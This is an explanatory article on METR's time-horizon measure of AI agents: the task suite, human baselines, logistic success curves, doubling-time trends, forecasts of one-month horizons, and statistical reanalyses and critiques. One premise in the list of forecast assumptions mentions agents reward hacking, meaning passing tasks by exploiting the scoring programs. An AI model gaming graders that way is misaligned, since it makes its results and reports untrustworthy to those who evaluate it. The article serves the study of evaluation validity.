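# Critiques of extrapolating AI task-horizon growth to transformative automation

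## How task horizons are measured and turned into forecasts

The time horizon measures how much work an AI agent can complete on its own, stated as the time the same work takes a person. An agent here is a language model connected to tools such as a command line, so that it can write code, run it, read the result and try again over many steps. METR, a non-profit research organization in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and reported that the horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the New York Times compared the resulting chart to Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development.

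Many forecasts begin by extending the chart's line. If the trend continued, agents that handle tasks of several hours today would handle month-long tasks within a few years and year-long tasks some time after. Some forecasters then predict transformative automation, meaning that AI does most of the work people now do for pay, or enough of it to change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Critics dispute both steps, and many of their objections depend on details of how METR measures task horizons.

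### Tasks, people and agents

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), uses 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a software developer up to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation, and a 56-minute task is to work out the rules for converting data between two formats from examples, then write a script that does it. The last seven tasks, from the RE-Bench benchmark, are machine learning research engineering problems that take about eight hours each.

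Every task consists of written instructions, any files the work requires, and a program that scores the result. METR designs them as low-context tasks, which a newcomer can do from the instructions without knowing the organization or the project. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, gives several reasons for staying close to software. METR worries most about AI that speeds up AI research, and software skills are directly relevant to that. AI developers also concentrate on these skills, and a program can easily check the answers. Rein accepts that the focus on software may overstate what agents can do in fields that developers have neglected.

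METR then determines the human time for each task. It pays baseliners, who are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, to make timed attempts at the tasks, with bonuses for success and speed. The 2025 study used more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a type of average that limits the effect of one very slow person. For RE-Bench, METR instead fixes the human time at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. For 21 tasks with no usable human attempt, a researcher estimated the time.

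The human time for a task excludes failed attempts, although only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left the failures out because people often failed for reasons that have little to do with a task's length. They lacked one particular skill, got bored, or gave up early because the pay scheme rewarded moving on to an easier task. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failures probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are. They also computed a horizon for the human baseliners, using the same method as for agents. It came to about an hour and a half, although METR had paid these people for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low because of the same unrelated causes of failure, but it is still a reason not to read an agent's two-hour horizon as "as good as a person for two hours".

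METR then runs each agent on every task several times (eight in the 2025 study, six in its more recent evaluations), with the same instructions and tools that the baseliners had. The scoring program marks each run, and METR converts graded scores into a pass or fail. The agent's speed and cost don't affect the result. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish, and more than 80% of the successful runs in the 2025 study cost less than a tenth of what a human engineer would have charged for the job.

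### The success curve

At this point METR has, for each agent, a list of tasks with their human times and the agent's passes and failures. The success curve connects the two. Let t be the human time of a task and p the agent's probability of completing it. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian, METR assumes that

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It is zero when p is 50%, positive when success is more likely than failure, and negative when it is less likely. On the right, log₂(t) rises by one each time the human time doubles, so each doubling lowers the log-odds by β, while α sets the agent's general level of performance. METR chooses the α and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

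When p is 50%, the left side of the equation is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β and the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). When p is 80%, the left side is log 4, about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). For example, a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 would have a 77% chance of completing a half-hour task, 65% for a one-hour task, 35% for a four-hour task and 23% for an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Real agents in the 2025 study also had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

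The 50% is an average over different tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a single task is often much higher or lower. METR's web page of running estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a person therefore explains only part of how hard it is for an agent.

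Thomas Kwa, lead author of the 2025 study, pointed out in a January 2026 note for METR that the 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements, because both are calculated from the curve's two parameters, α and β. An agent's 80% horizon can even fall when it improves on very hard tasks. Statisticians have since proposed other shapes for the curve, but no shape would make a 99% horizon measurable on the present task suite. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, with almost no faulty tasks.

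METR calculates its margins of error by randomly resampling task families, tasks and runs from its data and refitting the curve thousands of times. The resulting 95% intervals usually extend by a factor of about two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, METR first estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote of having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

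### The trend, and the end of the ruler

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizon of each leading model against its release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240, and the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. The success curves are fitted without release dates, so the exponential trend comes from the data rather than the method. Linear and hyperbolic growth both fitted the data badly.

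Kwa and colleagues reasonably trust this slope more than the horizon of any one model. If a suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for machines, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which raises the whole line without changing its slope. They also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes and changes in open-source software, and again found exponential growth, but with a much shorter doubling time of around 70 days. Part of that speed is probably an artefact, because the people who estimated task times seem to have set them too low for the easiest tasks, which makes the older models look weaker than they were.

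In January 2026 METR replaced the suite with *Time Horizon 1.1* (TH1.1), which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly where instructions were confusing or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR measured human times for only five of those 31, and the other 26 use estimates. The new suite did not change the long-run doubling time but shortened the recent ones.

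| Models released | Doubling time, old suite (TH1) | Doubling time, new suite (TH1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days* |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

*METR did not rerun the models from before 2023, so this figure uses their old estimates.

The recent trend steepened because the estimates for old models went down and those for new models went up. For example, the estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell 57%, while GPT-5's rose 55%. METR attributes this to the added tasks having a slightly different distribution of difficulty. That explanation is reasonable, and it means the doubling time depends partly on which tasks METR includes. The difference between doubling times of 165 and 131 days is small compared with the growth itself, but it compounds quickly when a forecaster projects the trend over several years.

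On February 20, 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results on the new suite, TH1.1. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the model's estimated horizon as 11 hours 59 minutes, after METR corrected an error in the fitting procedure. That same month, METR's *February 2026 progress report* called the suite "nearly saturated". A benchmark is saturated when it has too few hard tasks left to tell the best agents apart. No task in TH1.1 takes longer than 30 hours, so the suite has few tasks long enough to show where a strong agent's success rate falls. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer, and METR now attaches a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR added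 much longer tasks in November in its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### From twelve hours to a month

The usual target for extrapolation is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues chose it for two reasons. First, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would exceed human performance at writing large software applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees take about a month to start being useful, so an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the context of a job as they do.

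Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, is a convenient starting point because the suite can still measure horizons of that length. A working month of 167 hours is about 14 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. At seven months per doubling, models would reach it after 27 months, in May 2028. At 3.6 months per doubling, they would reach it after 14 months, in April 2027. The faster rate equals tenfold growth per year, the pace in the title of the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings from 12 hours, which models would reach in mid-2030 at the slower rate and in May 2028 at the faster one.

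The 2025 study forecast later dates for a one-month horizon on software tasks. Its central estimate was mid-2029, with a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 in the introduction and an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 in the discussion section. Even the slow rate, counted from Opus 4.6, now gives a date slightly before mid-2028, where both ranges begin. The fast rate agrees with a second scenario in the paper, in which growth follows the 2024–2025 trend and a one-month horizon comes in 2027 or even late 2026. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in that scenario because it was based on seven models.

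Simple extrapolation has so far been too cautious, if anything. Starting from o3's 110 minutes and doubling every seven months gives a frontier horizon of about five hours by February 2026, less than half of what METR measured. Early in 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that continuing the 2019–2025 trend from Opus 4.5's five hours implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By February, Opus 4.6 had already made more than half of the doublings needed to reach that level. One estimate from a nearly saturated task suite is weak evidence of a new growth rate, but it is some evidence that the trend was not already flattening.

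An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast dates far more than an error in the measured horizon, because it applies to every doubling still to come. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was six hours and not twelve, the forecast needs one more doubling, which takes seven months at the slow rate and less than four at the fast one. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the difference with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes and was eight doublings short of a month, or 4.8 years at the rate they used. Halving o1's horizon would delay the date by 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. They use the same reasoning to defend the forecast against critics of the measurement, arguing that even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead in under a decade to agents that complete a large fraction of the software tasks that now take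 people days or weeks.

### What a horizon does not mean

METR warns against several readings of its chart. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Combining many small tasks also doesn't make a long one. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense has parts that depend on one another, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault.

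METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, and gives three reasons. First, the human times come from people with little context, comparable to new hires or freelance contractors, so an experienced employee would need less than eight hours for an eight-hour task. Second, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Third, most jobs involve other people and kinds of success that no program can score.

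In a note for METR, Kwa cautions that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean a manager can hand over every shorter task, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation either, because an agent that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. The meaning of very long horizons is also unclear. Kwa asks whether an agent with a three-year horizon would match a person who gets regular feedback from a manager over three years or one who does the job entirely alone. METR's suite had no tasks with repeated human interaction, so its measurements could not answer this question.

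In the same note, Kwa still defends the long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months and a straight extrapolation of it to a one-month horizon around 2030. These claims are about software and research tasks and do not amount to a forecast that AI will take over most paid work. However, Kwa and colleagues write that they cannot rule out that a system with a one-month horizon would be transformative, even at 50% reliability.

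### The premises of the larger forecast

Some readers draw much stronger conclusions from the chart than its makers do. For example, the post *METR time horizons now 10x year* says the current rate suggests a median of three years to artificial general intelligence, although it also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Forecasting transformative automation from the chart requires at least six premises, and critics have challenged all of them.

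1. The fit is sound. The success curve and the trend line have to describe the data well enough that other reasonable statistical choices would give similar results, including at the long end, where tasks are few and most human times are estimates.

2. Success half the time is informative. Either a 50% success rate is already useful, or the horizon at high reliability grows in step with it. METR expects the second, because the 50% and 80% trends run parallel, but it cannot measure the very high success rates that some work demands.

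3. The tasks resemble paid work. A constant gap between the two would do limited harm: if agents' horizons on everyday work were ten times shorter than on the suite, the forecast would slip by 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the slow rate. A gap that widens over time, or work that agents cannot do at any length, would do much more.

4. The scores are earned. Agents must have passed by doing what the task intends and not by reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring. Benchmark targeting must not have inflated the results either, that is, training or selecting models on similar tasks so that scores rise more than general ability. Kwa notes that anything a program can grade can also serve as training material, which makes it hard to build a suite that does not flatter the models at all.

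5. Growth continues. Kwa and colleagues expect limits on computing power to slow the trend somewhat, and the automation of AI research to speed it up. Rein compares the trend to an economic model, since behind it are firms that have been putting ever more money and computing power into training, and the economy may not be able to fund that indefinitely.

6. Long horizons suffice for automation. An agent that completes a month-long, well-specified software project half the time would still have to find its place in organizations where somebody must decide what the project is, supply what the instructions leave out, and answer for the result.

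## Statistical reanalyses of METR's data

METR publishes the passes, failures and human completion times behind its chart, and several statisticians have refitted them. Estimates of an individual model's horizon are sensitive to the choices made in the analysis. METR puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but other reasonable choices give seven hours or even five. Varying the same choices hardly changes the estimated doubling time of horizons, although it does depend on how analysts define a horizon and on which tasks METR includes.

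### Estimating ability and difficulty together

METR's success curve treats all tasks that take humans the same time as equally hard for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped that assumption and refitted METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 using item-response theory, a family of methods best known from educational testing. These methods estimate every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, from the full table of successes and failures. Tasks that strong models often fail get a high difficulty, and models that succeed at such tasks get a high ability.

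If α is a model's ability and θ is a task's difficulty, the probability p of success follows

log(p/(1−p)) = α − βθ

with one slope β for all models. The difficulty θ is the sum of f(log₂ t), which depends on the task's human time t, and a deviation, which lets a task or a whole task family be easier or harder than others of the same length. METR's formula is the special case in which f is a straight line and the deviations are zero, except that METR gives each model its own β. Nguyen and Fithian let f be a spline, a flexible curve that in their version can rise or level off but never fall.

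The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a half-hour task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. An increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects much less improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump.

To check that the new curves were better and not just more flexible, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. Their curves predicted better than METR's best version on all twelve measures they used. Most of the gain comes from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of the revised horizons for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new curves almost coincide for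 the strongest models, so the correction changes the latest points on the chart, which forecasters extend, less than the earlier ones.

The same reanalysis shows that repeated runs contain less information than METR's formula assumes. If an agent's runs on a task were independent, all of them would have the same outcome about 60% of the time, but they actually do 83% of the time. Running an agent eight times on one task therefore provides much less information than running it on eight different tasks, and extra runs cannot make up for the shortage of long tasks.

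Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities α without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be an exact match. Their own estimated horizons match METR's less well. METR's straight-line formula thus seems to have measured ability, which rose steadily while the newly estimated horizons jumped across the flat stretch. This supports the trend, which stays straight under a different method. It is not independent evidence for the doubling time, because Nguyen and Fithian chose the scale for α to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. They explicitly do not challenge the exponential growth.

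### How far a single horizon can move

Alexander Barry tested METR's own modelling choices in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR prompted by an error it had just corrected. Until March 3, the fitting procedure penalized steep success curves, a form of regularization meant to keep estimates from becoming extreme. The penalty made every curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so growth looked slightly faster than it was. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every seven months, a 20% cut delays the projected date of a one-month horizon by about two months.

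Failures on very short tasks can lengthen an agent's estimated 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a person a few seconds, yet agents occasionally fail them. These failures flatten the whole fitted curve, so it crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Barry replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this change could only improve the agent's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

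Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Across recent models, they lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on unseen task families, and Nguyen and Fithian later used it as their baseline.

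The selection of tasks can matter even more. About 15% of the suite is public, and an analyst could reasonably exclude those tasks in case models have seen them in training. Excluding them changes the 50% horizon by no more than 10% for most models, but lowers it by 40% for Opus 4.6. Nearly all of that drop comes from the five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on three of them, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25% and 50% of its runs on those three. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Barry suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the result in a suite of this size.

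Barry is least sure about the human times. Nguyen and Fithian point out that 29% of them are expert estimates, used because METR had no valid measurement. From tasks with several successful attempts, Barry calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. For the expert estimates, 80% fall within a factor of four. These errors don't average out among the longest tasks. Some tasks rank among the longest only because their recorded times are too high, and a strong agent gets undeserved credit for completing them.

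Barry tried two corrections. The first caps every human time at eight hours, which lowers recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. The second adds more noise to the human times, measures how the horizons change, and extrapolates back to zero noise. This lowers the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%. The figure is rough, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Barry cannot rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

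| Treatment of the data | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with correction for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The last figure is 1.2 doublings below METR's estimate, which would delay a one-month horizon by about eight months if horizons double every seven months, or by about four months if they double every 3.6 months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives METR's 95% interval for the model as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range includes every number in the table, though the lowest only just, so quoting the interval along with the estimate already allows for most of what Barry found.

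METR's decision to leave out failed human attempts makes its horizon estimates too low, since a person who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for failed attempts and found that horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The true correction may be smaller, since many baseliners gave up for reasons unrelated to a task's length, but it could still offset much of the reduction from Barry's noise correction.

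### What moves the doubling time

ErnestScribbler also tested how errors in the human completion times affect the trend. METR's calculation treats each time as exact. The reanalysis treats it as an estimate, with a larger error where few people succeeded or where METR had only a guess, and carries that error through to the horizons and the doubling time. This widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation.

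This stability is expected, since an error common to all human times shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. The effect on a forecast is small. Changing a seven-month doubling time by 10% moves the forecast date of a one-month horizon, counting from Opus 4.6, by less than three months.

An error would have to grow or shrink with task length to change the doubling time much. ErnestScribbler raises one possibility that nobody outside METR can check, which is that more skilled baseliners took the harder tasks. They would have worked faster than the people who did the easy tasks, so the long tasks would look too short in comparison. If the people on the longest tasks were twice as fast, for example, there would have been 8.5 doublings instead of 7.5 between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, and Opus 4.6. The doubling time for that period would be 12% shorter. ErnestScribbler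 has asked METR for the data to test this. The bias would mean that METR has understated the growth, so finding it would do little to help critics of the extrapolation.

Corrections that affect only the newest models are a more serious problem for the fast recent growth rates. Barry's noise correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 but reduced Opus 4.6's by a third. Excluding the public tasks has a similar effect. In METR's estimates, the horizon rose from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to twelve for Opus 4.6, a factor of 2.4, but on private tasks alone it rose by a factor of roughly 1.5. Errors of this size have little effect on a trend fitted to dozens of models, but they can distort a growth rate calculated from only the last three or four, and some of the shortest published timelines use such rates.

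Changing the definition of a horizon has a far larger effect than any of these errors. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replaces the fixed 50% threshold with the success rate of METR's human baseliners at each task length. A model's horizon is then the task length up to which it succeeds more often than they did. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and models would reach human-level horizons in about 2026 or 2027.

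The difference comes mostly from the slopes of the curves. Human success also declines with task length, so the human and model curves cross at a shallow angle, and a small rise in the model's curve moves the crossing point a long way. If the human curve were 72% as steep as the models' curves, the crossing point would double 3.6 times as fast as the 50% horizon, the ratio the post reports, without any additional progress by the models. The human curve is also a doubtful standard, because a model can overtake baseliners who gave up early even if it is no better at the work. The result is still a useful warning, because comparing an agent with people is at least as natural as comparing it with a fixed 50% success rate, and the choice more than triples the apparent speed of progress.

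### Four shapes of growth

A doubling time can predict future horizons only if growth stays exponential. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) tested whether the data support that assumption. Moss fitted an item-response model to the TH1.1 results for models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. METR estimates the horizons first and then the trend, but Moss estimated abilities, task difficulties and the growth of ability over time together, so uncertainty about each carries over to the others.

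Moss compared four shapes for the growth of ability. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth of horizons. A quadratic curve bends upward and gives superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. A power law can bend either way, and the one fitted to this data bends upward. The fourth shape is an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling. All four fit the past data about equally well but lead to different forecasts, as the following dates for the 50% horizon show. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true date with 95% probability if the assumed shape and the other assumptions are right.

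| Shape of growth in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

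Moss included a 125-year horizon because the forecasting group AI Futures has used it as the threshold for an AI that can automate coding. The choice among the three growth shapes without a ceiling matters little for a one-month horizon, where their central dates span ten months. It matters more for forecasts further beyond the data, which depend more on what the forecaster already believed about the shape of growth, and at 125 years the central dates span two and a half years.

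Thomas Kwa of METR replied in the comments that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all the models and reported that the four shapes still fit about equally well. The longer series bends visibly around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and no single smooth curve describes it well. Moss also tried a shape in which ability becomes infinite at a definite date, but the data did not move the estimate of that date from where the starting assumptions had put it.

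This result gives little support to either side of the debate. Critics are right that METR's data do not exclude a plateau, but the data do not favor one either. METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, both later than Moss's last data point, count against a plateau at late-2025 levels. The data also allow for superexponential growth, but anyone who expects it needs evidence about its causes, which the chart does not contain. If growth stays exponential, Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. METR's figure for models released since 2023 is 131 days, also 4.3 months. The two analyses use much the same runs and human times, so their agreement confirms METR's arithmetic but does not test the underlying data.

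### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. The argument starts from the fact that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. "An 80% chance on one-hour tasks" can therefore refer to a one-hour task of average difficulty, which Moss calls the typical case, or to a one-hour task picked at random, which Moss calls the marginal case.

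The two definitions differ because no success rate can exceed 100%, so hard tasks pull the average down more than easy ones can lift it. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of completing each task in the easier half of one-hour tasks and a 50% chance for each task in the harder half. Its chance on a random one-hour task is about 75%, but its chance on a task halfway between the two in difficulty, measured in log-odds, is 91%. At a success rate of 50%, this asymmetry disappears and the two definitions agree.

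Moss argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, and that METR had computed something like the typical horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, while Moss calculated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of less than a minute.

Kwa disagreed about what METR computes, arguing that METR fits its curve to the results of all tasks of a given length, so the curve already averages over easy and hard tasks and comes closer to the marginal horizon. The numbers for Opus 4.5 fit this account poorly, since METR's 42 minutes is close to neither Moss's typical figure of 110 minutes nor the marginal figure of 5. A statistician who works with METR presented a separate Bayesian model that also used the marginal definition, but its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's rather than a tenth as long. The statistician tentatively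 suggested that Moss had mixed tasks with measured human times and tasks with guessed ones. Errors in the guesses would then look like real differences in difficulty and make the spread in difficulty too wide. Moss conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's method as the typical one, and said that 80% horizons depend heavily on prior assumptions until somebody models the human times properly.

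Later work mostly supports METR here. Nguyen and Fithian also average over the spread in task difficulty, and for the strongest models their curves almost coincide with the simple logistic ones. Barry's alternative curves for recent models tend to raise the 80% horizon. METR's 80% horizons may be wrong by a factor of two, and are more likely too short than too long, but Moss's claim of a tenfold overstatement has not held up. Even if Moss had been right, the projected date for a one-month 80% horizon would have moved only from February 2029 to October 2030, assuming exponential growth.

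### Human time as a measure of difficulty

In *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, Adam Scholl (2025) disputes the assumption, shared by all of these reanalyses, that the time a task takes a person is a sensible scale for what an AI can do. Scholl points out that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and asks whether Amundsen's achievement was three fifths as hard. Tasks can be hard because they require physical labor, computation, persuasion or scientific insight, and Scholl doubts that time can serve as a common unit for all of these. Scholl also cannot think of a sense in which Isaac Newton's unusual productivity came from a long time horizon, which suggests that the measure does not describe people either.

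Scholl argues that METR's restriction to software does not remove the difficulty, because software engineering ranges from making a web page to inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Nobody knows whether progress on the first is a measurable share of progress toward the second. Scholl compares the extrapolation to predicting the moon landing from Paleolithic canoeing records. Another concern is that benchmarks will tend to overstate what AI can do in general, because they need tasks with a known criterion of success, and developers can train models on exactly such tasks.

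One commenter on the post argued that AI minds have different limits from human ones, so a good measure for AI need not explain differences between people. Scholl answered that people are still the main source of evidence about capable agents. Another commenter defended the horizon as an empirical regularity, pointing out that researchers already rely on patterns no theory explains. A language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, and that error is related to many practical skills. Scholl agreed that a measure can predict well without describing anything fundamental, but thinks there is much less evidence for a horizon trend than for those patterns. A co-author of METR's 2025 study objected that Scholl had described its validity checks too narrowly. Scholl accepted a correction on one point but maintained that none of the checks showed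 whether horizons predict world-changing abilities.

Part of this disagreement can be tested, because human time would predict an AI's success poorly if it were an incoherent scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that it predicts success well overall on METR's software suite, except among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. They also note that when METR applied its method to questions about videos, human time correlated only weakly with the models' success. Scholl's objection is therefore too strong as a criticism of the software suite but has some support outside it. It is strongest for kinds of work that no one has measured. The suite contains no task that resembles discovering information theory, and a good fit on bug fixes and model training is weak evidence about how long an agent would need to make such a discovery.

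### Capability without a natural scale

Gregory Lewis, whom Nguyen and Fithian list among the chart's critics, raised a different problem in August 2026. Saying that AI improves exponentially requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements, as on a thermometer, and Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. If one candidate scores six out of ten on a mathematics exam and another scores four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not 50% better.

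METR estimates a time horizon of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this increase would be larger than all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes.

Lewis suspects that the exponential trend reflects how human task times grow, not how AI improves. The time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder relative to their ability, so steady improvement in AI would look exponential when measured in human hours. The data fit this idea. Lewis found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the plain percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes, at about one doubling per six percentage points. This is the expected result if the task lengths are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, because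 there are nearly 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours, and each covers about 6% of the tasks. If AI completes another 6% of the tasks every few months, its horizon will double every few months.

Lewis considers the reply that hours are a meaningful unit in their own right because employers pay for labor by the hour, so an agent that can do tasks twice as long might be twice as useful. Lewis sees some merit in this, but notes that an agent that can do eight-hour tasks still cannot do a day's work, and prefers to judge AI by economic results such as revenue and employment.

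The argument weakens forecasts less than it may seem to. A forecast of a one-month horizon by 2028 requires only steady gains in ability and a stable relation between ability and human time, not an AI 14 times as capable as Opus 4.6. If Lewis is right, those gains are ordinary and linear, which arguably makes it easier to believe they will continue. The argument does more to weaken claims about what happens once AI reaches that horizon, because a fourteenfold increase in the horizon gives no reason to expect AI to be 14 times as useful or dangerous.

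Lewis also offers an explanation for the acceleration in 2024. Around that time, the best models had completed most of METR's short single-step tasks and began to make progress on the longer HCAST ones. A long task requires many steps in a row to succeed, so a small improvement in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of completing the task. If an agent's reliability on each of 20 steps rises from 95% to 98%, its chance of completing all 20 rises from 36% to 67%. Constant progress would then produce a steeper line on HCAST than on the short tasks, and the bend in the chart would result from METR combining the two sets of tasks. This difference between the sets would also explain why Opus 4.6's horizon fell when Barry removed its failures on short tasks.

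If Lewis is right that the bend comes from the tasks, the acceleration is not a sign of faster progress in AI, but the faster doubling time could still be the better guide to longer tasks. The earlier slope would describe tasks of a few seconds, and the later one tasks of minutes and hours, which have more in common with month-long projects. Lewis's explanation therefore does not justify returning to the slower rate in forecasts.

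### Beyond the tasks in the suite

The reanalyses largely agree on the doubling time, but they are not independent replications, because they use overlapping tasks, runs and human times. Any peculiarity of METR's suite therefore affects them all. When METR (2026) revised its tasks, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell by a fifth. Each of ErnestScribbler's variations on a fixed set of tasks changed it by less than half as much. Barry also regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any statistical method.

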